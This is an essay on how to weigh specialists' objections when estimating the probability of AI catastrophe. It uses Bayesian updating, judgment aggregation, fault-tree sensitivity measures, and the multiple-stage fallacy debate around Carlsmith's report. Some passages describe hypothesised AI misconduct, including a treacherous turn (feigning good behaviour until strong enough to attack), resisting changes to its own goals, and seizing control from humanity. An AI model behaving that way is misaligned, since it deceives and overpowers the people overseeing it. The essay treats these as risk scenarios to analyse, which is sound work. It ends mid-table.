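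Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. This is a difficulty for some of the steps. For example, economists, machine-learning researchers and philosophers could all claim expertise on whether an AI system would seek power, and each group could accuse the other two of trespassing. It seems more useful to ask what evidence each group has than to decide which field the question belongs to.

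### Judging a specialist from outside

Specialists in the same field also disagree, and an outsider must then decide whom to believe. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence an outsider might use: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals by people who know the field, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

A specialist's interests are often the easiest thing to find out about. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An employee of an AI company who plays down a danger has an obvious interest, and so does a researcher whose funding depends on the danger being taken seriously. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to detect, because the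 field's members will agree with one another.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Someone who can't predict an eclipse can still see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly. Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, but specialists do make predictions that can be checked later, such as that no AI system will manage a certain task within five years. A specialist who has often been right about these deserves more weight. It is less clear how much a good record on short-term questions should count for distant ones, and Carlsmith has given reasons for deferring only a little to superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

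Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that a novice can use any of Goldman's tests in the cases that matter. If a car's new brake pads work well, the customer learns that the mechanic is good at fitting them, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, building excellent robots doesn't show that an engineer can predict what robots will do in 2050. In a long dispute, both sides usually have credentials, allies and ready answers. Levy argues that telling a distorting interest from a harmless one, or healthy agreement from herding, takes expertise the novice lacks, and that a novice who tries is close to trespassing. He thinks the tests help people extend their existing trust to new people and claims, but that those who trust the wrong institutions will go further wrong by applying them.

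Levy seems right about disputes of this sort, but a reader can revise a probability without deciding which side is correct. They need only a rough idea of how likely the specialist would have been to object if the step were true, and how likely if it were false. If they can't judge these likelihoods well, they can use a range.

### Treating the objection as evidence

Let T mean that the step is true and O that a specialist objects to it. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of the step after the objection:

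P(T | O) = P(T) × P(O | T) / [P(T) × P(O | T) + P(¬T) × P(O | ¬T)].

Suppose a reader gives a step a 30% chance of being true, and thinks a specialist would object 90% of the time if it were false and 60% of the time if it were true. The chance that the step is true and the specialist objects is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the chance that it is false and the specialist objects is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. An objection therefore lowers the step's probability to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.63), or about 22%. If the specialist would object only 10% of the time when the step was true, the probability would fall to about 4.5%. A reader who can't choose between 60% and 10% should use the range from 4.5% to 22% when calculating the new total.

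A specialist might object to a true claim 60% of the time, because outsiders may have explained it badly, or because the specialist may know all the difficulties and mistake them for impossibilities. An objection that the specialist would probably have made even if the claim were true is only weak evidence against it.

With the same figures, silence would have been stronger evidence than the objection. A specialist who examined the step would stay silent 40% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, so silence would raise the step's probability from 30% to about 63%. Someone who collects only objections, and never asks what the other specialists in the field thought, will therefore estimate too low a probability.

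This is also why a single objector from among many fields is weak evidence. The fields behind a composite estimate have thousands of specialists, and the ones who disagree are the most likely to write about it. For example, a field might have 100 specialists, each with a 50% chance of objecting if the step is false and a 5% chance if it is true. If the reader picks one of them at random and that person objects, the step's probability falls from 30% to about 4%. But if the reader has only heard that somebody in the field objects, the probability stays at almost 30%, even if it is the same person making the same objection. This is because, if the specialists make up their minds independently, at least one of them would object more than 99% of the time even if the step were true.

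When nearly the whole field objects, this explanation no longer works. Take the weaker figures again, with objections 90% of the time if the step is false and 60% if it is true. Ten specialists who reached their views independently, and who all object, would bring the step down from 30% to about 0.7%. If the other nine simply repeat what the first one says, it stays at 22%. Goldman proves the general point. Let H be the claim that the step is false, and let X and Y be two specialists who both believe H. Then Y's agreement adds something to X's only if

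P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

A guru's devoted follower fails this test because the follower agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong. Somebody who copies X only 40% of the time also fails if that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Goldman says Y can pass by having separate evidence, such as their own experiment, or by listening to X's reasons and looking for flaws in them that X never considered.

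Levy points out that scientists constantly depend on one another for good reasons. For example, a biologist with no special expertise in evolutionary theory accepts it partly on trust. An outsider will struggle to tell when such dependence has gone too far, but it helps to ask whether the members of the field have examined the step at all. A thousand economists who have never thought about superhuman AI don't form a consensus on how it would behave, even if most of them would dismiss the question.

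So far the reader has treated the specialist's opinion as evidence without looking at the reasons for it. Goldman distinguishes two ways of learning from an expert's argument. A listener may be able to judge the premises and see that they support the conclusion. A listener who can't judge the premises may instead infer from how well the expert argues that the expert probably knows best. Most arguments mix claims that anyone can assess with claims that only specialists can.

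For example, a manufacturing engineer might say that an AI system could never run a chip factory, because a factory needs thousands of skilled workers and they would refuse to work for it. The reader has to take the engineer's word about the number of workers. But whether they would refuse is not an engineering question, and plenty of people work for employers they have never met. If the workers would not refuse, the argument fails, however distinguished the engineer is. The engineer's opinion may still deserve some weight, because the engineer may have other reasons that are harder to explain.

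If readers can check a reason, they should weigh it on its merits, whoever gives it. They should then give weight to the engineer's testimony only for what they couldn't check. If they have verified the whole argument and the engineer had no other reason for the opinion, the engineer's belief adds no evidence, and counting it would count the same argument twice.

### Three specialists and three steps

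Suppose a route has three steps, one each from economics, robotics and machine learning, and the reader consults a specialist in each field. Each specialist gives the step in their own field a 10% chance and each of the other two an 80% chance, and so puts the probability of the whole route at 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 6.4%. The reader could combine their opinions in several ways.

| Rule | Value used for each step | Total |
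|---|---|---|
| Take each step from the specialist in that field | 10% | 0.1% |
| Average the three totals | None | 6.4% |
| Average the three opinions on each step, then multiply | About 57% | 18% |

All three rules start from the same nine numbers, but the highest answer is about 180 times the lowest. The three specialists all have the same total, yet two of the rules give a different one.

Legal scholars know a simpler version as the doctrinal paradox. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires that the contract was valid and that the defendant did what it prohibited. The first judge accepts both claims, the second accepts only the first claim, and the third accepts only the second. Each claim has majority support, but two of the three judges find the defendant not liable. The three specialists are a more extreme case. If 80% counts as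 accepting a step and 10% as rejecting it, two of the three accept any given step, but all three reject the conclusion.

This problem extends beyond majority voting. List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no rule can turn every combination of consistent individual opinions into a complete and consistent collective opinion while treating all people alike and all propositions alike. Their theorem concerns yes-or-no judgments, and probabilities leave more room for compromise. But the reader still has to decide whether to give some people's opinions more weight than others', and whether to combine opinions on the steps or on the conclusion.

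Taking each step's probability from its own specialist means that every number comes from the person who knows most about that step. The specialists may simply have picked up their 80% figures from the people who made the case for catastrophe, in which case those figures are like the opinions of Goldman's followers. But the specialists may share a mistake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that specialists in general badly underestimate advanced AI, in which case each step has a probability of 55%, and a 90% chance that they don't, in which case each has a probability of 5%. Each step taken alone still has a probability of 10%. But the chance that all three are true is now about 1.7%, roughly 17 times the 0.1% we would get if the steps were independent, because if one specialist is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

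Averaging the totals preserves the one thing the specialists agree on. It is also coherent, since it amounts to assuming that one of the three is right about everything and that each is equally likely to be that person. On this assumption, the first step has a probability of about 57%. If it turns out to be true, its critic is probably not the one who is right, so the critics of the other two steps become more credible. The second step then has a probability of 47%, and the third, if the second is also true, has 24%. Multiplying the three gives 6.4%. But the assumption is hard to accept when each person is an expert on only one step, because the economist being wrong about economics is a poor reason to trust the roboticist more about robots.

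Averaging the estimates for each step first makes sense if nobody has much special knowledge of that step, which may be true of AI systems unlike any that exist. The outsiders may also correct a specialist who mistakes familiar difficulties for permanent ones. But on every step, the two outsiders together have twice as much influence as the one person who has studied it.

Other rules fall between this one and full deference. If the specialist's opinion gets half the weight on each step and the outsiders share the rest, the estimate for each step is 45% and the total is about 9%. If the specialist gets four-fifths of the weight, the estimate for each step is 24% and the total is about 1.4%.

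The specialist seems to deserve most of the weight when the objection relies on a well-understood mechanism, and much less when it is a guess about conditions nobody has observed. It is best to choose the weight for each step before calculating the total, because anyone who tries several weights first will be tempted to keep the one that gives the answer they expected.

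## Calculating how far the total should move

Once the reader has decided how far to believe a specialist about one step, they can calculate the effect on the total. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a reader gives an 80% chance that somebody will build very capable AI, and thinks that three routes could then lead to catastrophe. The first is a takeover, in which an AI system seizes control from humanity. This requires that the system pursues goals that conflict with people's (50%), that seizing control serves those goals better than trading with people would (80%), and that the system has the physical means to succeed (30%). Each figure assumes that the earlier steps hold, so if very capable AI exists, the probability of a takeover is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 12%. Also assuming that very capable AI exists, the reader gives 8% to people gradually losing influence until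 catastrophe results, and 5% to people causing a catastrophe by misusing AI or by seizing power with it.

Assume also that the routes are independent once very capable AI exists, so that following one makes the others neither more nor less likely. Humanity then avoids all three with a probability of 0.88 × 0.92 × 0.95, and the total is

0.8 × (1 − 0.88 × 0.92 × 0.95) = 18.5%.

Adding the three routes together would give 0.8 × 25%, or 20%, because it counts the futures that lie on two routes twice.

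### Changing one step at a time

A roboticist now persuades the reader that the probability of sufficient physical means is 10%, not 30%. The probability of takeover falls from 12% to 4%, and the total becomes 0.8 × (1 − 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.95), or 12.9%. The total has fallen by less than a third, although the probability of the disputed step fell by two-thirds.

The table shows this change and several others, each made to the original figures.

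| Change | Takeover, if very capable AI exists | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 18.5% |
| Physical means: 30% to 10% | 4% | 12.9% |
| Seizing control pays better than trade: 80% to 40% | 6% | 14.3% |
| Conflicting goals: 50% to 10% | 2.4% | 11.8% |
| All three of these changes | 0.4% | 10.4% |
| Very capable AI: 80% to 40% | 12% | 9.2% |

If the reader accepts what the roboticist, an economist and a machine-learning researcher each say about their own step, the probability of a takeover falls from 9.6% to 0.3%. Both figures account for the chance that nobody builds very capable AI. But the total only falls to 10.4%, because the other two routes together have a probability of 10.1%.

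The three objections also lower the total by less than the sum of their separate effects, because each removes part of the same 12%. Alone, they lower it by 5.6, 4.2 and 6.7 percentage points, and subtracting all three from 18.5% would leave 2%. If the roboticist's objection is applied first, the total falls by 5.6 points. The economist's then removes only another 1.4, and the machine-learning researcher's 1.1, which leaves 10.4%. A different order would change the individual contributions but not the final total.

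Halving the probability of very capable AI lowers the estimate more than all three objections combined, because every route in the example requires such AI. Someone who doubts that anyone will build it can therefore lower the estimate a lot without knowing anything about takeovers.

An expert may also be more worried than the reader was. If the roboticist had raised the probability of sufficient physical means to 50%, the total would have risen to 24.1%.

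### Sensitivity

The sensitivity of the total to a step is the amount by which the total changes per unit of change in that step's probability, with the others held fixed. To derive it, let q be the step's probability. Let T₁ be what the total would be if the step were certainly true, and T₀ what it would be if the step were certainly false. Then

total = q × T₁ + (1 − q) × T₀ = T₀ + q × (T₁ − T₀).

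The total is a straight-line function of q, and its slope is the sensitivity, T₁ − T₀. Reliability engineers use the same quantity to find out which parts of a system matter most, and call it Birnbaum's measure, after Zygmund William Birnbaum, who proposed it in 1969. Haugen and Rausand's *Importance of Basic Events* defines it for fault trees as the derivative of the top event's probability with respect to the probability of one event below it.

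For physical means, T₁ is 38.0% and T₀ is 10.1%, so the sensitivity is 0.28. Changing the estimate for this step by ten percentage points moves the total by 2.8 points, and the roboticist's twenty-point change moved it by 5.6.

The 0.28 is also the probability that physical means are critical, meaning that whether there is a catastrophe depends on them. Rausand's *Component Importance* shows that Birnbaum's measure equals this probability for any component of a system. In the example, physical means are critical if very capable AI exists, its goals conflict with people's, seizing control benefits it more than trade, and neither of the other routes occurs. The probability of all this is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.92 × 0.95, or about 0.28. In the other 72% of cases, the outcome is the same whether or not the AI system has the physical means.

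The next table gives the sensitivity for each number in the example. The last column shows that sensitivity multiplied by the step's current probability, which is the most that a complete refutation could take off the total. Engineers call this the improvement potential.

| | Current probability | Sensitivity | Most that a refutation could remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI | 80% | 0.23 | 18.5 points |
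| Conflicting goals | 50% | 0.17 | 8.4 points |
| Seizing control pays better than trade | 80% | 0.10 | 8.4 points |
| Physical means | 30% | 0.28 | 8.4 points |
| Gradual loss of influence | 8% | 0.67 | 5.4 points |
| Misuse or seizure of power by people | 5% | 0.65 | 3.2 points |

Within the takeover route, the total is most sensitive to the least likely step. Rausand finds the same for a machine that needs all its parts to work, where the least reliable part is the most important. But completely refuting any of the three steps would remove the same 8.4 points, because the route requires all three. Halving the probability of any one step would also have the same effect whichever step it was, lowering the total to 14.3%.

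The total's high sensitivity to the gradual loss of influence is easy to overlook, because nobody in the example has objected to that figure and a reader focused on robots may have given the 8% little thought. If it should have been 18%, the total is too low by 6.7 points, which is more than the roboticist's objection lowered it. Haugen and Rausand recommend starting with rough estimates for everything, calculating Birnbaum's measure, and then spending most of the time on the events for which it is high. How far each number could plausibly move also matters. If the figure for physical means could reasonably be anywhere from 5% to 60%, the total could vary by about 15 points, while a range of 3% to 20% for the gradual loss of influence would vary it by about 11.

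Birnbaum's measure doesn't depend on the probability of the step itself, which Haugen and Rausand say one may regard as a weakness. It is useful here because a reader can work out how much an objection could matter before asking the specialist for a number. But the measure depends on the probabilities of the other steps. If the reader has already accepted the economist's objection, the sensitivity to physical means is 0.14 instead of 0.28, so the roboticist's objection can move the total only half as far.

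If there is only one route to catastrophe, T₀ is zero and the total changes in proportion to the step's probability, so cutting that probability by two-thirds cuts the total by two-thirds. The same is true if every route shares the step. If the step belongs to only one of several independent routes, the total falls by the drop in that route's probability multiplied by the chance that no other route leads to catastrophe. In the roboticist's case, the probability of takeover fell by 6.4 points, from 9.6% to 3.2%, so the total fell by 6.4 × 0.92 × 0.95, or 5.6 points. The total can't fall below T₀, however strong the objection is.

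These rules assume that changing one step leaves the others unchanged. Rausand warns that the usual definition of Birnbaum's measure doesn't work for components that depend on one another, such as two pumps that fail in the same flood. An objection that affects several routes at once has a larger effect than the table shows. The reader can still calculate T₁ and T₀, but first has to adjust the other probabilities in each case.

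### Believing the specialist in part

So far the reader has accepted each specialist's number outright. Suppose instead that the reader gives the roboticist's 10% a weight of 70% and their own 30% the remaining weight. The new figure for physical means is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30%, or 16%, and the total is 14.6%. Averaging the two totals, 12.9% and 18.5%, with the same weights gives the same result, because the total is a straight-line function of the step.

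With more than one objection, it matters whether the weights are applied to each step or to the total. If each of the three specialists gets a weight of 70% on their own step, the total is 11.4%. If the total with all three objections accepted gets a weight of 70% and the original total gets 30%, the result is 12.8%. The lower figure applies if the specialists' errors are independent, and the higher one applies if all three are right or wrong together, perhaps because they share a view about how far AI can go.

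*A model based approach to AI existential risk*, which turns Carlsmith's six premises into an interactive model, gives the general formula. For two uncertain quantities x and y,

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y),

where E is the mean and cov is the covariance, which is positive if x and y tend to be high together. Multiplying the means is correct only if the covariance is zero.

A reader who can't settle on one figure for a step can put both ends of a range into the formula. For example, a reader who thinks the roboticist's objection should lower physical means from 30% to somewhere between 4.5% and 22% gets a total between about 11% and 16%. If the reader needs one number, it should be based on the mean of the range rather than the median. Suppose a route has two independent steps, and the right probability for each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The route's probability is then 1%, 9%,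 9% or 81%, with equal chances. The median is 9%, but the probability of catastrophe is the mean, 25%, the same as if each step were given 50%. Similarly, in the interactive model, increasing the uncertainty about all six of Carlsmith's values lowered the median result from 5% to about 0.75% but barely changed the mean. Greater uncertainty about the steps is therefore not by itself a reason to think catastrophe is less likely.

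### Bostrom and Goertzel on three steps

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, made this kind of calculation for a real disagreement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI system far more intelligent than humans would probably be dangerous. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel shared some of his concern but disputed several of his arguments. Baum and colleagues matched three of the disagreements between Bostrom and Goertzel to conditions in ASI-PATH, Barrett and Baum's fault tree, in which an AI system improves itself until it can dominate the world.

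The first disagreement affects whether people would contain such a system in time. Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which a system with bad goals behaves well while it is weak and attacks once it is strong enough. Goertzel thought a moderately intelligent system would find the deception too hard to keep up, and would reveal its goals before it learned to hide them. Baum and colleagues named this possibility the "sordid stumble".

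Bostrom and Goertzel also disagreed about how hard it would be to give an AI system goals that people would approve of. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build a system that only wanted to calculate the digits of pi than one with anything like human values. Goertzel took up Sotala's argument that human values are harder to learn than most concepts, but that AI systems are getting better at learning complicated things.

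If people fail to give a system good goals, it might still acquire them by itself. Bostrom argued that a system would resist any change to its goals, because it is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future. Goertzel suggested that nearly all superintelligent minds might converge on the same values, though he admitted that these could include much that people would find abhorrent.

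Baum and colleagues then chose a probability to represent each man's position on each condition, and weighted each position by how plausible they found it.

| Condition | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel | Weighted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% | 10% | 90% | 51% |
| People fail to make the goals safe | 90% | 40% | 30% | 70% | 55% |
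| The AI system fails to make its own goals safe | 95% | 50% | 90% | 10% | 90.5% |

They set the tree's other three conditions to 100%, so the probability of catastrophe is the product of the last column, about 25%. Bostrom's figures alone give 51%, and Goertzel's alone give 10%. Weighting the two men equally on each condition gives 26%, but averaging their totals gives about 31%, for the same reason that the three specialists' objections gave two different answers.

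The disagreement about people's ability to provide safe goals affects the total most. Starting from the weighted figures, siding entirely with Bostrom on that condition gives a total of about 42%, and siding entirely with Goertzel gives about 18%. Settling the much-discussed argument over the treacherous turn would only leave the total between 25% and 30%. The total is slightly more sensitive to containment than to either of the other conditions, but the two positions on containment are only ten percentage points apart. Baum and colleagues kept them close because containment also depends on other things, such as how fast the system improves itself.

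This also limits the error in the total if they chose the wrong weight. They favoured the sordid stumble partly because the AI systems of 2017 could recognise faces but were nowhere near able to outwit people through elaborate deception. A reader today would have to reconsider that judgment given current systems. But even if the weights on containment were reversed, with 90% on Bostrom, the total would rise only from 25% to 29%.

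Baum and colleagues presented all these values as illustrations. Neither Bostrom nor Goertzel supplied the probabilities, and Baum and colleagues put little effort into choosing them. They thought 25% was probably too high, because they had assumed somebody would certainly build an AI system able to improve itself. The top event of their tree is a global catastrophe caused by superintelligence, which isn't the same as extinction or a permanent loss of control. The weights also assume that either Bostrom or Goertzel is right about each condition. Baum and colleagues said the total could be almost anything if both could be wrong.

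### Doubting the whole argument

An objector may also doubt the argument as a whole, perhaps because they think the list of routes is badly drawn up or that it is a mistake to describe AI systems as having goals. Changing a single entry can't account for that kind of doubt. The 18.5% in the invented example is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, so the reader also has to allow for the chance that it isn't.

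Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out how to do this. Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs, and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A).

The last line of a risk calculation gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. P(A) is how likely the reader thinks the argument is to be sound, and P(X | ¬A) is the background estimate, which is how likely the reader would think catastrophe was if the argument were worthless.

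Their main example is a report that puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is flawed, one chance in a thousand that the disaster happens. The probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. They concentrated on very small risks because a small chance of error changes those estimates most. With the same two chances, an estimate of 10% would fall only to about 9.99%. Estimates of AI catastrophe are much larger than one in a billion, but the chance that the argument is flawed is also much larger than one in a thousand, so the correction can still be considerable.

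Suppose the reader of the invented example trusts the argument 70% and has a background estimate of 5%. The estimate is then 0.7 × 18.5% + 0.3 × 5%, or 14.4%. If a critic persuades the reader to trust the argument only 10%, the estimate falls to 6.3%. It stays above zero because the reader would estimate 5% even without the argument.

Ord and colleagues suggest judging an argument's theory, model and calculations separately when deciding how far to trust it. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete when he estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because the physics of his day didn't include radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars probe to a calculation error, because one piece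 of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In the invented example, a reader might give 80% to the theory that very capable systems pursue goals in the relevant sense, 88% to the list of routes and steps if the theory is adequate, and 99% to the arithmetic. Multiplying these gives the trust of about 70%.

An objection to one step also moves the estimate less when the reader distrusts the argument as a whole. With 70% trust in the argument, the roboticist's objection lowers the estimate from 14.4% to 10.5%, a fall of 3.9 points instead of 5.6. The reader should not lower both the step's probability and their trust in the argument for the same reason, but lowering both would be fair if the objection also showed that whoever drew up the argument had been careless elsewhere.

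Distrusting an argument for catastrophe can lower or raise the estimate, depending on the background estimate. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument pushes very low estimates up and very high ones down.

| Background estimate | Total at 70% trust | Total at 10% trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13.0% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 13.2% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 14.4% | 6.3% |
| 25% | 20.4% | 24.3% |

Someone whose background estimate is 25% should become more worried when they learn that the argument is bad, because the argument was a reason to go below 25%. The table also shows that the background estimate hardly affects the answer for someone who trusts the argument but determines most of it for someone who doesn't.

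### Where a background estimate could come from

Ord and colleagues consider P(X | ¬A) the hardest term in their formula to estimate. They applied the formula to the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which critics feared might destroy the Earth. For illustration, they supposed that society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives and that the safety case had only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed. The experiment would then be acceptable only if the chance of disaster, given a flawed safety case, was below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume so low a figure without a substantive argument.

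A background estimate can draw on other arguments. Physicists argued that any black holes the accelerator produced would quickly decay. In case that was wrong, they added that such black holes couldn't lose their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If the first argument fails, the others still support a low estimate. Similarly, a reader who stops believing in the invented example may still fear AI for a separate reason that doesn't rely on the same assumptions.

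Another approach is to ask how similar claims have fared. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* combines Carlsmith's argument with estimates from outside it, and participants in a workshop on the model suggested giving the two equal weight. In the invented example, with a background estimate of 5%, equal weight would give 11.7%. The model's authors considered five classes of events or predictions to which AI catastrophe might belong:

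- the arrival of a new and more capable species, which has often displaced the species already there
- earlier predictions of human extinction or similar disasters
- claims that the present century is the most important in history
- long-range forecasts in general
- predictions that some technology would transform society.

The first of these suggests a fairly high estimate, and the others mostly suggest low ones. Predictions of catastrophe have often been wrong, even when detailed arguments supported them. One reason may be that people tend to mistake warnings about what will happen without countermeasures for predictions, and so underestimate the countermeasures. Predictions about new technologies have often exaggerated their effects. Since almost no century has permanently transformed civilisation, one might start with a very low probability that this one will. Someone who relies on these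 comparisons could easily put the background estimate at 0.1% or less.

The comparison with past centuries seems the weakest. Nobody then could have built very capable AI, whereas a reader who rejects one argument about its dangers still knows that companies are trying to build it. Holden Karnofsky argues that economic growth is now so fast that it can't continue at this rate for more than a few thousand years, so some dramatic change is likely soon. Past survival is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because people could only ever observe a planet that had survived. Ord and colleagues report this point, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom made about particle accelerators.

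Surveys are a poor source for the background estimate because most people who answer them have already heard the arguments for catastrophe. AI Impacts' median of 10%, for example, already reflects some of the arguments' influence, which a background estimate should exclude.

Sceptics often say that they can find no particular flaw in the case for catastrophe, but that abstract arguments with many steps are often wrong in unexpected ways. This is a reason to lower P(A), but not by itself a reason to change the background estimate. The doubt has to be very strong to produce the lowest estimates. Suppose a sceptic has a background estimate of 0.01% and puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%. If they accept the original figures for the steps, they must give the argument only about a one in 200 chance of being sound. Even if they accept all three specialists' objections, which bring the calculated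 total down to 10.4%, they must still put that chance below 1%.

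## Checking the calculated total against a direct estimate

Someone who has multiplied the steps can also estimate the probability of catastrophe directly, and the two figures often disagree. Suppose the steps multiply to 4%, but the same person would have said 15% if simply asked. The multiplication rule is a theorem of probability, so it can't be the cause of the disagreement. The direct estimate may include routes to catastrophe that the steps leave out, in which case the figures are for different events. If they are for the same event, the person's beliefs are inconsistent, and either the steps or the direct estimate must change.

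### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that when the two estimates differ, the error is usually in the steps. He coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the alleged error of making an event look unlikely by splitting it into many stages and giving each too low a probability. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains the idea with an example from American politics.

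In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and so at most about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied that Trump's chance was now 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, but prediction markets, where people bet on such events, put it at 75%.

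According to Arbital, people make three errors when they reason this way. First, they don't condition properly on the earlier stages. Silver knew that he needed conditional probabilities, but he was probably picturing Trump as he seemed in August, and a Trump who had already won four stages would be a much stronger candidate. Second, they treat optional stages as required. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, which Trump avoided by collecting enough delegates beforehand. Third, they prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list can make almost anything look unlikely, and even six stages at 90% each give a total of only 53%.

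Arbital concedes that Trump's success doesn't show 2% was wrong in advance. The gap between 25% and 75% is better evidence that it was, though the comparison is a little unfair to Silver. The markets knew how many delegates Trump had won, while Silver could condition only on Trump having survived four stages. The list of stages was probably not Silver's only mistake. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that later in 2015 he still put Trump's chances at "higher than 0 but (considerably) less than 20 percent", and quotes his later admission that he had got the race wrong.

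### Conditioning in words and in fact

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work, meaning whether future technology could revive people frozen at death. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had conditioned each probability on the earlier steps. For example, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He said he had looked for alternative routes but found none worth adding, because he gave physical revival, rather than a computer simulation of the frozen brain, less than a 0.1% chance. He admitted that an early version of his estimate had too many categories of "other" failures, which together came to 75%.

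Kaufman also defended the method in general. Businesses often predict how many visitors to a website will buy something by estimating what share will get through each step, and he says these predictions do much better than a single guess at the final figure. This is a fair point, but a business can count how many visitors get through each step and correct its estimates, which nobody can do for the steps to AI catastrophe.

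He accepted one of Yudkowsky's points, which is that it is hard to imagine three surprising things happening and then judge the fourth as if one had really seen them happen. A more recent dispute turned on this. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book on superhuman AI, and split the danger into five stages:

- somebody builds superintelligent AI agents (90%)
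- ordinary training fails to give them acceptable goals (30%)
- more sophisticated methods fail too (30%)
- humanity doesn't shut the AI down after a near miss (40%)
- the AI is able to kill or disempower everyone (80%).

The product is 2.6%. The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he had explicitly conditioned each stage on the failure of the earlier safeguards. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that saying so is not enough to avoid the error.

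Invented numbers can illustrate Harms's worry. Suppose that giving AI systems acceptable goals is equally likely to be easy or hard. Ordinary training and the more sophisticated methods each work 95% of the time if the problem is easy and 45% of the time if it is hard, so each has a 70% chance of working overall. But if ordinary training has already failed, the problem is probably hard, and the chance that the other methods work drops to 49%. Someone who still used 70% would be treating an unconditional probability as a conditional one. Correcting that one stage would raise the blogger's total from 2.6% to 4.4%. If his 70% already accounted for the failure of ordinary training, no correction is needed.

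### Whether survival needs everything to go right

Soares raised a different complaint in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He said that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about every step, the answer will tend towards 1 in 2ⁿ for an argument with *n* steps. That is about 1.5% for Carlsmith's six premises and 12.5% for the version with three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between them, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected how Carlsmith had divided up the argument.

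Soares thought the remedy was to list what survival requires as well as what catastrophe requires. In his example, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and competent researchers who take the problem seriously. Someone might give these 50%, 75% and 60% (he said these were not his own numbers), which makes survival only 22.5% likely. If they also gave catastrophe 5%, the remaining 72.5% would go to futures in which humanity neither survives nor suffers a catastrophe, so at least one of the two estimates must be wrong.

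The error could well be in the list of requirements for survival, because its entries may be optional. If the technical problem is very easy, ten years might be enough to solve it, and with sixty years humanity might solve a hard one. Splitting survival into many requirements can also exaggerate the danger, as an example from Harms shows. To survive superintelligent AI for a century, humanity has to survive it every year. Someone who thinks a 99% chance of survival sounds reasonable for each year gets a 63% chance of doom over the century.

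Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave a reason why survival might require many things to go right. He thought the six premises led people to ask whether a particular AI system would disempower humanity, when they should ask whether the world would reach a state in which nobody deploys such a system. If 20 developers each had an independent 95% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all of them avoided it would be only 36%. Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a state was important, but he thought that estimating the chance of a good future more broadly would bring in many other matters, such as the misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI.

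In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith defended splitting an argument into steps when its conclusion requires several things to happen. For example, the chance that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them is the product of several small probabilities. He thought an argument should be split only as far as its structure requires, and that any common cause of several steps should have its own entry. He suggested rapid AI progress and general incompetence in governments and institutions as possible common causes. He also said he was considering revising the fifth premise, because an AI system that can do a trillion dollars of damage may often be able to disempower everybody. But he saw little connection between how hard it is to make AI safe and how soon powerful AI arrives.

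### What Carlsmith's reviewers answered

Open Philanthropy asked a number of people to review Carlsmith's report and give their own values for the premises. Carlsmith published the results in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table shows nine of the reviews, with a short label for each of the six premises.

| Reviewer | Feasible | Incentives | Hard to make safe | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
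|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
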